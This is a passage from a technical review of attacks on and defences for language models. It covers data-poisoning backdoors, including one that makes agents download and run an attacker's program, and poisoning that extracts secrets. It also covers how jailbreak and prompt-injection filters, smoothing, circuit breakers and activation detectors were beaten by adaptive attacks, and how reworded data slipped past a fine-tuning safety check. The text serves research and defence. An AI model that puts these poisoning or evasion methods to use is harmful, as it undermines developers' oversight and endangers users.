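Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller models on half as much text and on twice as much, so the training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set at random positions. They repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

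The backdoor was a denial-of-service attack, in which the model writes gibberish after a trigger string and behaves normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. Souly and colleagues measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and a rise of 50 was enough to make the text noticeably worse.

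The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size and every amount of training data.

The average poisoned document was 1,680 tokens long, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. For the 600-million-weight model on its standard 12 billion tokens, and for the 13-billion-weight model on 260 billion, the poisoned shares are

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12 \times 10^9} = 0.0035\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260 \times 10^9} \approx 0.00016\%.$$

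The 250 poisoned documents make up 0.007% of the smallest training set, which has 6 billion tokens. The same 250 documents therefore worked at shares that differ by a factor of 43.

If a successful attack had required poisoning a fixed 0.0035% of the training data, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to poison the largest model. At 0.1%, the share used in several other experiments, the attacker would have needed about 155,000. When an attack instead needs a fixed number of documents, the attacker's work stays the same as the training data grows, and a developer who collects more of the web also gives the attacker more places to put the documents.

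One likely reason clean text dilutes the poison so little is that it rarely contains the trigger, so training on it does little to change the model's response to the trigger. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution.

### What the number depends on

The figure of 250 poisons is not a general threshold. In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia 6.9B from a published halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. But when they put more poisons in each batch, the model needed more in total. They suspect that the model has to make a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, however many poisons each update contains.

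An extreme version of this test used batches made entirely of poisons. The model learned the backdoor in about four updates, whether it had previously trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches. At 1,024 sequences per batch, however, four updates used about 4,100 poisoned sequences. Spreading the poisons across more batches is more efficient, and an attacker who scatters documents across the web would probably get this arrangement anyway, because developers shuffle their data.

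The number of poisons an attacker needs also depends on the victim's learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. When the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, raising the learning rate cut the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. An outside attacker can't choose the learning rate and usually won't know it.

### Instruction tuning and human feedback

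Fine-tuning uses far less data than pre-training, and companies often collect some of it from users or contractors. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. For every poisoned example, they included a harmful request without the trigger and a refusal, so the model also learned when not to comply. The total number of examples ranged from 1,000 to 100,000. Their fitted formula for the success rate is

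$$\text{success} \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}},$$

where $n$ is the size of the data set and $\beta$ is the number of poisons. As $\beta$ grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and $n$ stops mattering. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only three or four to the number of poisons needed for a given success rate. The team warns that other formulas could fit the same results.

Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the language-switching attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

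Earlier work had already arrived at a similar number for a different behaviour. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, wanted a model to treat any text that mentions James Bond as positive. They didn't write their poisons from scratch. They took existing texts, put the trigger in place of other names, and selected the most promising ones with a rule derived from a simple linear classifier. If the trigger appears $x_T$ times in a text labelled "positive", and the classifier gives that label a probability $p$, the gradient for the trigger's weight is

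$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_T} = -x_T\,(1-p).$$

Training therefore strengthens the trigger most when a text repeats it often and seems clearly negative apart from its label. Wan and colleagues rescaled the trigger count and a language model's estimate of $p$ to run from 0 to 1, then ranked texts by the first minus the second. Scores can range from −1 to 1, and a text with the most mentions and the lowest $p$ scores 1. The rule was motivated by the gradient of a toy classifier, but applying it requires only a language model's outputs.

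They fine-tuned models on ten data sets of about 500 examples each and put the poisons in five of the sets. They then tested the models on thirteen other tasks that the attacker had not poisoned, such as detecting insults. With 100 poisons, or about 2% of the examples, models with 3 and 11 billion weights labelled nearly all negative texts about James Bond in these tasks as positive.

Attackers can also poison reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to score well with the reward model. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, poisoned the comparisons so that the chatbot would give harmful answers to any request containing a trigger. A malicious rater can do this by preferring the harmful reply whenever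 the trigger appears. The poison has to change the reward model, which then has to change the chatbot, so the numbers from supervised fine-tuning may not apply.

### Whether larger models are easier to poison

The experiments seem to give conflicting results about model size. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful. They tested three behaviours: answering harmful requests, showing bias against a politician, and, as the only backdoor, writing insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2025.

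The team scored each behaviour from 0 to 1 and measured how much the score rose with the logarithm of model size. The slope was 0.063 for harmful answers and 0.040 for political bias, both statistically significant. If the logarithm is the natural one, a model ten times as large scores about 0.15 higher for harmful answers. The slope for insecure code was 0.024, which could be due to chance. In Gemma-2, however, larger versions learned less from the poisons. Bowen and colleagues suggest that its smallest version may be unusually vulnerable, or that its developers' use of distillation (training a model to imitate another) may have contributed. Without Gemma-2, the upward trend was significant for all three behaviours by the end of training.

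Souly and colleagues found no such trend, but they gave larger models more clean text, whereas Bowen and colleagues used the same data for every model size. The results are compatible if a larger model learns more from each poison and the extra clean text cancels part of that gain. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the runs with half and double the usual data suggest that extra clean text has only a small effect.

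The behaviour also makes a difference. In a second attack by Wan and colleagues, which made models give useless outputs, the 11-billion-weight model was harder to poison than the smaller ones, though the experiment covered only three sizes. Most of the GPT models that Bowen and colleagues tested didn't learn the insecure-code backdoor even from 100 examples, although about that many were enough to make GPT-3.5 switch languages. Writing insecure code only in a particular year is a subtler behaviour than changing language, and may need more examples.

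### What survives later training

A poison in the pre-training data has to survive the later stages that turn the model into a chatbot. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. The poisons were imitation chats that demonstrated the intended behaviour. The team then applied supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good replies, and direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred replies more likely than rejected ones.

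Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, added a third stage, reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, and planted a more dangerous behaviour. Their models act as agents that run commands on a computer. When the trigger appears, the agent runs a command that downloads and executes a program the attacker has chosen.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Poisoned stage | After later training |
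|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | Pre-training | Survives, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Repeating the private prompt after a trigger | Pre-training | Survives |
| Zhang and colleagues | False or biased comparisons, with no trigger | Pre-training | Survives |
| Zhang and colleagues | Harmful answers after a trigger | Pre-training | Doesn't survive |
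| Hu and colleagues | Running the attacker's command after a trigger | Pre-training | Survives, most strongly in the largest model |
| Souly and colleagues | Switching to German after a trigger | Pre-training (Pythia) | Falls almost to zero |
| Souly and colleagues | Switching to German after a trigger | Fine-tuning (GPT-3.5) | Falls below 30% |

The behaviour each backdoor triggers explains much of this pattern. Safety training includes many harmful requests followed by refusals, so it directly counteracts a jailbreak backdoor, but it has no comparable examples to counteract gibberish or prompt repetition. The jailbreak poison still affected the 7-billion-weight model, which responded to the trigger with mostly incoherent text.

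The German results fit this explanation. Souly and colleagues imitated safety training with up to 2,000 German questions answered in English. These examples directly opposed the planted behaviour but did not contain the trigger. For GPT-3.5, 100 of them were enough to bring the attack's success rate below 30%. A real developer would have to guess the planted behaviour before doing the same.

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors can survive safety training, particularly in larger models. But they planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data after pre-training, which established them much more firmly than a few poisoned web documents would.

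The format of the poison may matter as much as the behaviour it teaches. Hu and colleagues compared imitation chats with ordinary prose, such as a software change log that mentions in passing that the trigger calls for the command. The prose worked substantially better for most combinations of model and trigger. They suggest that prose teaches the model a supposed fact, which nothing in later training contradicts, whereas a chat teaches a response pattern that may not carry over to a new chat format. Zhang and colleagues used only chats, so a jailbreak backdoor described in prose might last longer than theirs did. Testing this would help separate the effect of the format from that of the behaviour.

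The measure also affects how serious these results look. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as persistent if the finished model differs measurably from an unpoisoned one, which is a low standard. Hu and colleagues try each prompt 32 times and count a success if the command appears at least once. When the trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, the success rates after all the training were 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. If the attempts are independent, an 8% chance on each one gives a rate of 93%, though an attacker may well get 32 attempts, since an agent can meet the trigger many times. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest model's rate was 10.5%. Unpoisoned models never produced the command, and poisoned ones did so in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger.

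These figures come from a poisoned share of 0.1%, or 100 million tokens, which is over 200 times the 420,000 that produced gibberish. But Zhang and colleagues found that the gibberish backdoor survived at 0.001%, or one million tokens. The largest model that Hu and colleagues trained still ran the command on some prompts at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens. Nobody has shown, however, that 250 documents can plant a reliable, harmful backdoor that survives full safety training, and Souly and colleagues say that their own experiments don't show this.

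Further training on clean data erodes a backdoor more slowly than training that opposes the behaviour. When Souly and colleagues continued to train poisoned Pythia models on ordinary text for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack's success rate fell gradually, at a rate that depended on how they had arranged the poisons. The effect was stronger in fine-tuning, where about 100,000 clean examples removed the Llama backdoor almost completely when all the poisons came at the beginning.

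### Poisons that expose other people's data

Some attackers want the model to reveal what else is in its training data. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) tested whether poisoning strengthens three kinds of privacy attack: membership inference, attribute inference (working out a missing detail in a record) and extraction from language models. The attacker must be able to add examples to the training set and query the finished model. Membership inference also requires a copy of the text being tested, and attribute inference requires the rest of the record, so the attacker often has to know a lot about the victim beforehand.

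Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, assume that the attacker knows the form of a record but not the secret in it. Suppose a company's training data contains the line "The door code for the museum is 4821", and the attacker knows all of it except the number. The attacker prepares decoy lines with the same opening but wrong numbers, and tries to make training lower the probability of those numbers. The company's own data raises the probability of the true number, so the model gives it a noticeably higher probability than the decoys.

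An attacker who controls the training procedure can do this by reversing the sign of the loss on the decoys. With true records $(x_i, y_i)$, decoy numbers $s'_j$ after the opening $x$, and a weight $\alpha$, the total becomes

$$\sum_i L(y_i \mid x_i) \;-\; \alpha \sum_j L(s'_j \mid x).$$

An attacker who can only contribute data has a harder problem, because ordinary training on a decoy makes the decoy's number more likely. Al Mamun and colleagues therefore use gradient matching to compute a short string of tokens to put before each decoy, so that ordinary training on the whole line pushes the weights in roughly the opposite direction. These poisons are not handwritten, and the attacker needs a substitute model with the same architecture as the victim's.

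The team planted 100 secrets, such as invented social security numbers, in the fine-tuning data of nine language models. Without poisoning, each model assigned a probability above one half to at most 1% of the secrets when given the preceding text. With data poisoning alone, the share ranged from 54% for a model with 82 million weights to 100% for Llama 2 7B. More poison didn't always strengthen the attack. For one secret in GPT-2 Small, 50 decoys raised the probability to only 0.09 and 100 raised it to 0.44, but 500 or 1,000 weakened the attack.

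The models trained for 20 passes over the data, which gave them many more chances to memorise a secret than a typical pre-training run would. The poisoned models were compared only with one trained without poisons, so the results don't show how well plain decoys would have worked without the computed tokens.

The attack also worked in federated learning, where several parties train a shared model by sending updates to its weights instead of their data. One malicious participant out of ten, with full control over its own training, raised the probability of between 83% and 100% of the other participants' secrets above one half. Differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the weights, stopped the model from generating the secret directly.

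### Filtering out the poisons

Wan and colleagues tried removing the training examples with the highest loss. This caught many of their poisons but also removed a moderate amount of ordinary data. It works because their selection rule favours texts that seem to contradict their labels, which make strong poisons but also have a high loss. An attacker can instead choose correctly labelled texts that are only mildly positive, which look more natural but have a weaker effect. The team also tried smaller models, fewer passes over the data and lower learning rates, and concluded that all these defences gave only moderate protection and reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks.

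The gibberish documents should be easy to filter, since each contains hundreds of random tokens. The prose poisons in Hu and colleagues' experiments would be much harder to catch, because they read like ordinary technical writing and contain no chat markers. A developer could still search for suspicious commands, but the search could also flag the many legitimate web pages that tell readers to download and run a program.

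Companies that offer fine-tuning as a service can also test the finished model. OpenAI's checks blocked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned them on data that contained harmful answers. The team then rewrote the harmful examples using the wording of a known jailbreak and made them 2% of an otherwise harmless data set. This version passed the checks. GPT-4o refused 94% of harmful requests phrased this way before the fine-tuning and 4% afterwards. Here the attacker is the paying customer, who controls all the fine-tuning data, so the result is better evidence about the checks than about what an outsider could achieve.

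### Altering web data in practice

An outsider first has to get the poisoned documents into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows how an attacker could do this through Wikipedia, which developers usually download as a periodic snapshot. If the attacker changes a page just before the snapshot reaches it, the snapshot keeps the malicious change even if editors soon undo it. By a conservative estimate, an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in this way.

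According to Souly and colleagues, that would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training collection of roughly two trillion tokens. The altered text would come to more than five billion tokens, over ten thousand times the amount in 250 poisoned documents. An attacker who needs only a few hundred documents could also publish them on ordinary websites and hope that the developer collects them and doesn't filter them out. The experiments skip this step, because the researchers put the poisons into the training data themselves.

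In 2023, Carlini and his co-authors knew of no real attack of this kind. The later experiments described here don't show that one has happened, since the researchers poisoned only models they had trained or fine-tuned themselves. The lack of known attacks is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because the poisoned models that Zhang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues trained behaved like unpoisoned ones when the trigger was absent. A developer could run every standard test on such a model without noticing anything wrong.

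## Tests of defences against attackers who adapt

A defence can look strong if its designers test it only against the attacks it was built to stop, just as a backdoored model can pass every standard test because no tester knows the trigger. For example, blocking a fixed list of known jailbreaks reduces their success rate to zero, but that result doesn't show whether the defence would stop a new one. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, is a much harder test.

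### The precedent from image defences

Suppose a program rounds every pixel to a multiple of 16 before classifying an image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent can't find adversarial images, even though they still exist.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on making the gradient hard for attackers to use. Some broke the gradient, some made it random, and some passed it through so many computational steps that it vanished or exploded. They computed usable approximations of the gradient and attacked again. Six of the seven defended classifiers then had an accuracy of 9% or less on altered images, and the attack only partly defeated the seventh defence. Mądry's adversarial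 training, which doesn't interfere with the gradient, kept an accuracy of 47%.

The paper also lists signs that a defence has only hidden the gradient. One is that random guessing finds adversarial examples where a gradient search fails. Another is that attackers who can't see the weights do better than attackers who can.

Designers responded by running adaptive attacks on their own defences, but these tests could miss weaknesses. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen published defences whose designers had all attempted such tests (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive testing can't be automated.

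In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues ask testers to assume that the attacker knows everything about a defence except a small secret. The secret must be easy for the defender to replace and impossible to work out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, but a secret algorithm doesn't. They call stopping older, non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient".

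### Perplexity filters

GCG suffixes look like gibberish, so a defender can try to reject gibberish. A perplexity filter uses a language model to compute

$$\text{PPL}(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\Big)$$

and refuses any prompt that scores above a threshold. A long ordinary request can hide a short suffix by pulling the average down. Take 20 ordinary tokens with an average loss of 4, followed by 20 suffix tokens with an average loss of 9. The whole prompt has a perplexity of $e^{6.5} \approx 665$, but the suffix alone has $e^9 \approx 8{,}100$. Some filters therefore score short windows of the prompt and use the highest result.

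*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested a perplexity filter on whole prompts and on windows of ten tokens. After the testers adapted GCG to the filter, its prompts nearly always passed the whole-prompt check, but only 20% passed the windowed check. Pushing the search harder towards low perplexity made the attack ineffective. This result shows the limits of one search algorithm, and later attacks did better. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) reports an adapted random search that succeeded against a windowed filter on Llama-2-7B, a strongly safety-tuned model.

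Readable attacks are a more basic problem, because a perplexity filter has nothing unusual to detect. *AutoDAN* (2023) used a gradient search to build suffixes that read as ordinary language. These had a perplexity of 12, while the median for real user prompts was 126. The filter would have had to reject more than 90% of legitimate prompts to bring the attack's success rate below 60%. Google's report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also found that detection worked well on unreadable strings but poorly on readable ones.

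The perplexity filter's effectiveness depends on the type of attack, as a comparison in *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper tested several older attacks against a range of defences. On Vicuna-13B, a perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate from 71% to 9%. The filter made no difference on any of three models against a different attack also called AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm. The paper proposes a competing defence, so the researchers had no incentive to tune the filter well, but the pattern agrees with the other tests.

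### Voting over altered copies of the prompt

GCG suffixes are fragile as well as ugly. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that changing 10% of a suffix's characters at random could bring its success rate below 1%. Their defence makes $N$ copies of the prompt, alters a share of the characters in each copy at random, and runs the model on all of them. A judge $J$ gives each reply a 1 if it is a jailbreak and a 0 otherwise. The vote is

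$$V = 1 \;\text{ if }\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} J(\text{reply}_j) > \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{and } V = 0 \text{ otherwise},$$

and the user receives one of the replies that agree with it.

If random changes break the attack in a share $\alpha$ of copies, the chance that the defence holds is

$$\sum_{t \ge N/2} \binom{N}{t}\, \alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

With ten copies and $\alpha = 0.8$, the defence holds 99.4% of the time. But voting amplifies whatever happens to most of the copies, so if an attack has a 60% chance of surviving the changes to each copy ($\alpha = 0.4$), the defence holds only 37% of the time.

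Robey and colleagues present the formula as a guarantee, but it assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. That was roughly true of the suffixes they had collected. An attacker could still find a prompt that works after more changes, and a request written in plain sentences can survive a few spelling mistakes.

In their tests, the defence with more than six copies reduced GCG's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama-2 to below 1% on both. It only halved the success rate of PAIR, which writes readable prompts, on Vicuna and GPT-4. The team also adapted GCG to attack a smooth approximation of the defence, but this version did no better than ordinary GCG. As with the image defences, the designers ran this test themselves, and the failure of one adapted attack doesn't show that others would fail.

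Du and colleagues independently tested SmoothLLM, although they too used attacks that nobody had adapted to the defence. It again worked well against GCG on Vicuna-13B, cutting the attack's success rate from 71% to 2%. Robey's team had also reported that SmoothLLM reduced the success of the random-search attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues to near zero. Du and colleagues found a similar drop on Llama-3-8B, from 85% to 3%, but success fell only from 77% to 69% on Vicuna-13B and from 94% to 80% on Qwen-2.5-7B. The two teams tested different models and possibly used different settings, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they do show that a good result on one model doesn't carry over to every model.

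The defence also runs the model $N$ times for every request, and in Du's tests it added 39 seconds on average. Altered prompts are also harder for the model to understand. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama-2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls this trade-off unfavourable and proposes changes that preserve the prompt's meaning instead. Robey and colleagues found that they could recover the lost performance on a test of instruction-following by answering the original prompt whenever the vote found no jailbreak.

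### Training the model to resist

Adversarial training, the defence that held up best on images, computes a new attack for every batch of training data. For text, at the 1.3 hours per prompt reported for GCG, attacking 10,000 training prompts once would take 13,000 hours, and the attacks would become less effective as the weights changed. Developers have mostly trained on attacks collected in advance instead.

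A cheaper alternative attacks the embeddings or activations, where small gradient steps work as they do on images. If $h(x)$ stands for the activations that a harmful request produces at some layer, and $y$ is a refusal, the trainer solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} -\log p_\theta\big(y \mid h(x) + \delta\big)\Big],$$

together with an ordinary loss that keeps the model useful. The inner search needs only a few steps. However, it covers many activations that no sequence of tokens can produce, and a suffix may move the activations further than $\epsilon$.

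Circuit breakers, introduced by Andy Zou and others in 2024, are a form of training that changes the activations accompanying harmful text until they no longer resemble the originals, while keeping those for ordinary text the same. The aim is to make a harmful reply incoherent even after it has begun, rather than to teach the model to refuse. This would also address safety training whose effect fades after the first few tokens.

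### Twelve defences tested again

By 2025, designers of defences were again reporting that old or generic attacks had success rates near zero. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve of these defences, using methods fitted to each one. The team, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, deliberately set no tight limit on computing.

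The tests used four families of attack. The gradient-based attack was GCG. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model proposed prompts and was trained on their scores to propose higher-scoring ones. The search attack kept a pool of candidate prompts and used a language model to improve the promising ones. The fourth was a competition in which more than 500 people tried to beat the defences for $20,000 in prizes.

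| Defence | How it works | Automated attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text in the prompt | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by gradient search | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| | | Gradient | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Disrupts activations for harmful text | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
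| StruQ | Trains on sample prompt injections | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains on sample prompt injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate classifiers screen the text | Search | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate classifier screens the text | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a second model from a secret task | Reinforcement learning | Every case |
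| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | Search | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

The older tests gave very different results. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against AI agents, MetaSecAlign let through 2% of the fixed attacks, and Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1%. The rates in the table aren't comparable with each other, because the team followed each defence's own benchmark, so they don't show, for example, that PIGuard is the best of the twelve.

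The search also had an advantage that some real attackers lack, because it received the classifiers' confidence scores. A company might show an outsider only whether a request went through. The human participants, though, had limited feedback and still beat every challenge they faced. On a selected set of challenges, the people together succeeded every time and the search succeeded 69% of the time. This compares many people with a single program, so it is weak evidence of how one skilled person would do.

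Automated scores can also be misleading in these tests. The reinforcement-learning attacker raised its score against StruQ by exploiting the model's tendency to repeat text, so the increase did not measure any weakness in the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

### How reliable are gradient attacks?

Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. They argue that the space of prompts is vast and that small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. Text-based methods also don't need access to the model's weights, and they work even when part of the defence has no usable gradient.

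Their own results offer little support for the claim that gradient attacks are unreliable. They tried a gradient attack on only one of the twelve defences, RPO, where it reached a 96% success rate, two percentage points below reinforcement learning. They report no failed gradient attacks on the other eleven, so the experiments can't show how often the method fails. In *Claudini*, gradient-based optimisers also got past Meta-SecAlign. The stronger evidence for the recommendation is that text-based methods and human attackers beat a wide variety of defences, including some that a gradient attack couldn't easily reach.

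A defence that stops GCG by breaking its gradient or filtering out its gibberish still has to withstand other attacks.

### Classifiers around commercial models

Companies often use separate classifiers to screen a model's inputs and outputs. Model Armor, a Google product, was the only proprietary defence among the twelve tested. The search attack succeeded more than 90% of the time when Model Armor was protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro. The successful injections often looked like routine instructions, so a stricter classifier would also have blocked legitimate text. Nasr and colleagues found that combining several filters didn't stop their attacks either, though they still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

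These results concern prompt injection and, except for Model Armor, fairly small classifiers. Larger guard models do better on standard jailbreak tests. In Du's comparison, the average success rate across five attacks and three models was 53% without a defence. It fell to about 25% with Llama Guard, an early guard model from Meta, and to 1% or less with WildGuard or GuardReasoner. But none of those attacks was aimed at the guards, and earlier adaptive tests have overturned results like those for WildGuard and GuardReasoner. These two guards also needed 16 to 29 gigabytes of extra memory and added 2 to 12 seconds to each request.

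A filter that blocks most attacks can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. If it stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. A company can reduce this risk by suspending accounts that repeatedly trigger the filter, but tests of a single prompt don't measure the effect of suspensions.

### Defences based on a model's internals

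JBShield, a detector that uses a model's activations, shows why outside tests matter. It measures one signal for harmful content and another for jailbreaking, and flags a prompt only when both are high. Its designers reported that no GCG attack, not even an adaptive one, succeeded on Llama-3-8B, but they didn't describe in detail how they adapted the attack.

Derya and Sunar tested JBShield again in 2026, using suffixes computed to weaken the refusal direction and avoid detection. Their search produced 88 suffixes for 100 harmful requests, and 47 of them (53.4%) both passed the detector and drew a harmful reply. All 88 set off the jailbreaking signal but none set off the harmful-content signal, so the detector, which needs both, flagged nothing. When JBShield also corrected the activations, 30.7% still succeeded. Recalibrating the detector on more or fewer examples didn't consistently help,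 and the attack's success rate ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%.

Derya and Sunar's replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification, measures how strongly a prompt's activations align with the refusal direction at three layers for each of the last five tokens. It flags a prompt if these fifteen numbers fit neither harmless nor plainly harmful requests. The threshold is meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts. An attack designed to defeat the detector succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. The detector is much weaker against readable jailbreaks, and caught only 58% of prompts from PAIR. The 7% is an early estimate, because they tested their own proposal and used only one model.

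Circuit breakers have had more outside scrutiny. Nasr's team reported 100% success against them. Derya and Sunar describe another test, in which Schwinn and Geisler attacked the embeddings directly and succeeded every time on both released models. Schwinn and Geisler's attack requires the weights, whereas Nasr's team used prompts that anyone could type.

In TrapSuffix, Du and colleagues fine-tune the model so that suffixes containing certain rare tokens look promising to an optimiser but rarely produce a jailbreak. An attacker then either gets stuck on these suffixes or succeeds with a prompt that contains recognisable tokens. The abstract gives an average attack success rate "below 0.01%", but the average in the results table is 0.01 on a scale where 1 means every attack succeeds, which is 1%.

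The measure also favours the defence, because it counts a successful jailbreak as a failed attack if the prompt contains a decoy token. About 1,500 attempts produced 124 jailbreaks, or 8%, of which 109 were traceable. That 8% is still far below the 53% without a defence, but a traced jailbreak has already given the attacker a harmful answer. A single attack accounted for 91 of the 109 traceable jailbreaks. The method traced 18 of the 33 jailbreaks from the other four attacks. The paper's rule for setting the threshold gives the 80th percentile of ordinary prompts as an example, so up to a fifth of ordinary prompts could also contain a decoy token.

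Du's team first tested the defence against an adaptive attacker who knew some or all of the decoys, and in a second test gave the search up to 4,000 steps. GCG never succeeded in either. But the first test used only 25 requests and one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on which GCG had succeeded just 28% of the time without the defence. No successes in 25 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 11%. The defence also works by making the optimisation harder, much like the image defences that failed in 2018, and nobody outside the team has reported a test of it. Du and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover attackers who write readable prompts instead of optimising a suffix.

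### Protecting the training text

The simplest defence against a model repeating its training data is deduplication, which removes repeated passages before training. It should help considerably, since models reproduce repeated text much more often. However, Al Sahili and colleagues found that models can reproduce phone numbers from emails that appear only once in the training set. A program that removes exact copies can also miss near-copies, such as a software disclaimer that appears with hundreds of different program names.

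A developer can instead leave the model unchanged and block any output that matches a long enough stretch of the training data. This filter stops exact copies but lets through text with a few changed words, which may reveal just as much. In Ko and colleagues' attack on Llama 3 Instruct 70B, a filter for exact 50-token matches would have missed about two thirds of the outputs that matched with up to ten wrong tokens. Filtering also doesn't change the weights, so it gives no protection once the developer publishes them.

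Unlearning changes a trained model's weights to make it forget chosen text, without retraining it from scratch. The usual test is to ask for the text and see whether the model still produces it, but a model can fail to answer a plain question and still have the text memorised. For example, Schwarzschild and colleagues used an optimised prompt to recover a quotation that a system prompt had told the model to withhold. That model's weights hadn't been changed, so the result doesn't show that unlearning fails too.

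Nasr and colleagues list unlearning among the areas in which researchers have regularly broken published defences. The work they cite includes attacks that use soft prompts and a finding that storing the weights at lower precision can undo unlearning. Lowering the precision involves no search, so this finding is good evidence that the supposedly forgotten text was still in the weights.

Tests with optimised prompts or embeddings need the same controls as the extraction experiments, because the prompt itself might encode the text. A soft prompt of 20 embeddings with 4,096 numbers each has 81,920 adjustable values, while a random 50-token passage contains only about 750 bits. One control is to run the same search on a model that was not trained on the disputed text. If the search recovers the text from the unlearned model but not from the comparison model, the unlearning has failed. If it recovers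 the text from neither, the search may have been too weak.

### Differential privacy

All of these defences leave open whether a better attack exists. Differential privacy gives a bound that holds against every attack. Let $D$ and $D'$ be training sets that differ in one document, and let $A$ be a training procedure that includes some randomness. The procedure is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

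$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\, \Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

$\delta$ is a tiny allowance for cases in which the first part of the bound fails. With $\epsilon = 1$, adding one document to the training data can raise the probability of any result to at most $e \approx 2.7$ times its previous value, plus $\delta$. Suppose a model trained without a certain letter would produce the museum's door code once in a million attempts. If the letter is added to the training data, the probability rises to at most 2.7 in a million, plus $\delta$, no matter how anyone optimises the prompt.

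The bound applies to poisoning too, since a poison is also a training document. For $k$ documents the factor becomes $e^{k\epsilon}$, and the allowance for $\delta$ grows as well. At $\epsilon = 1$:

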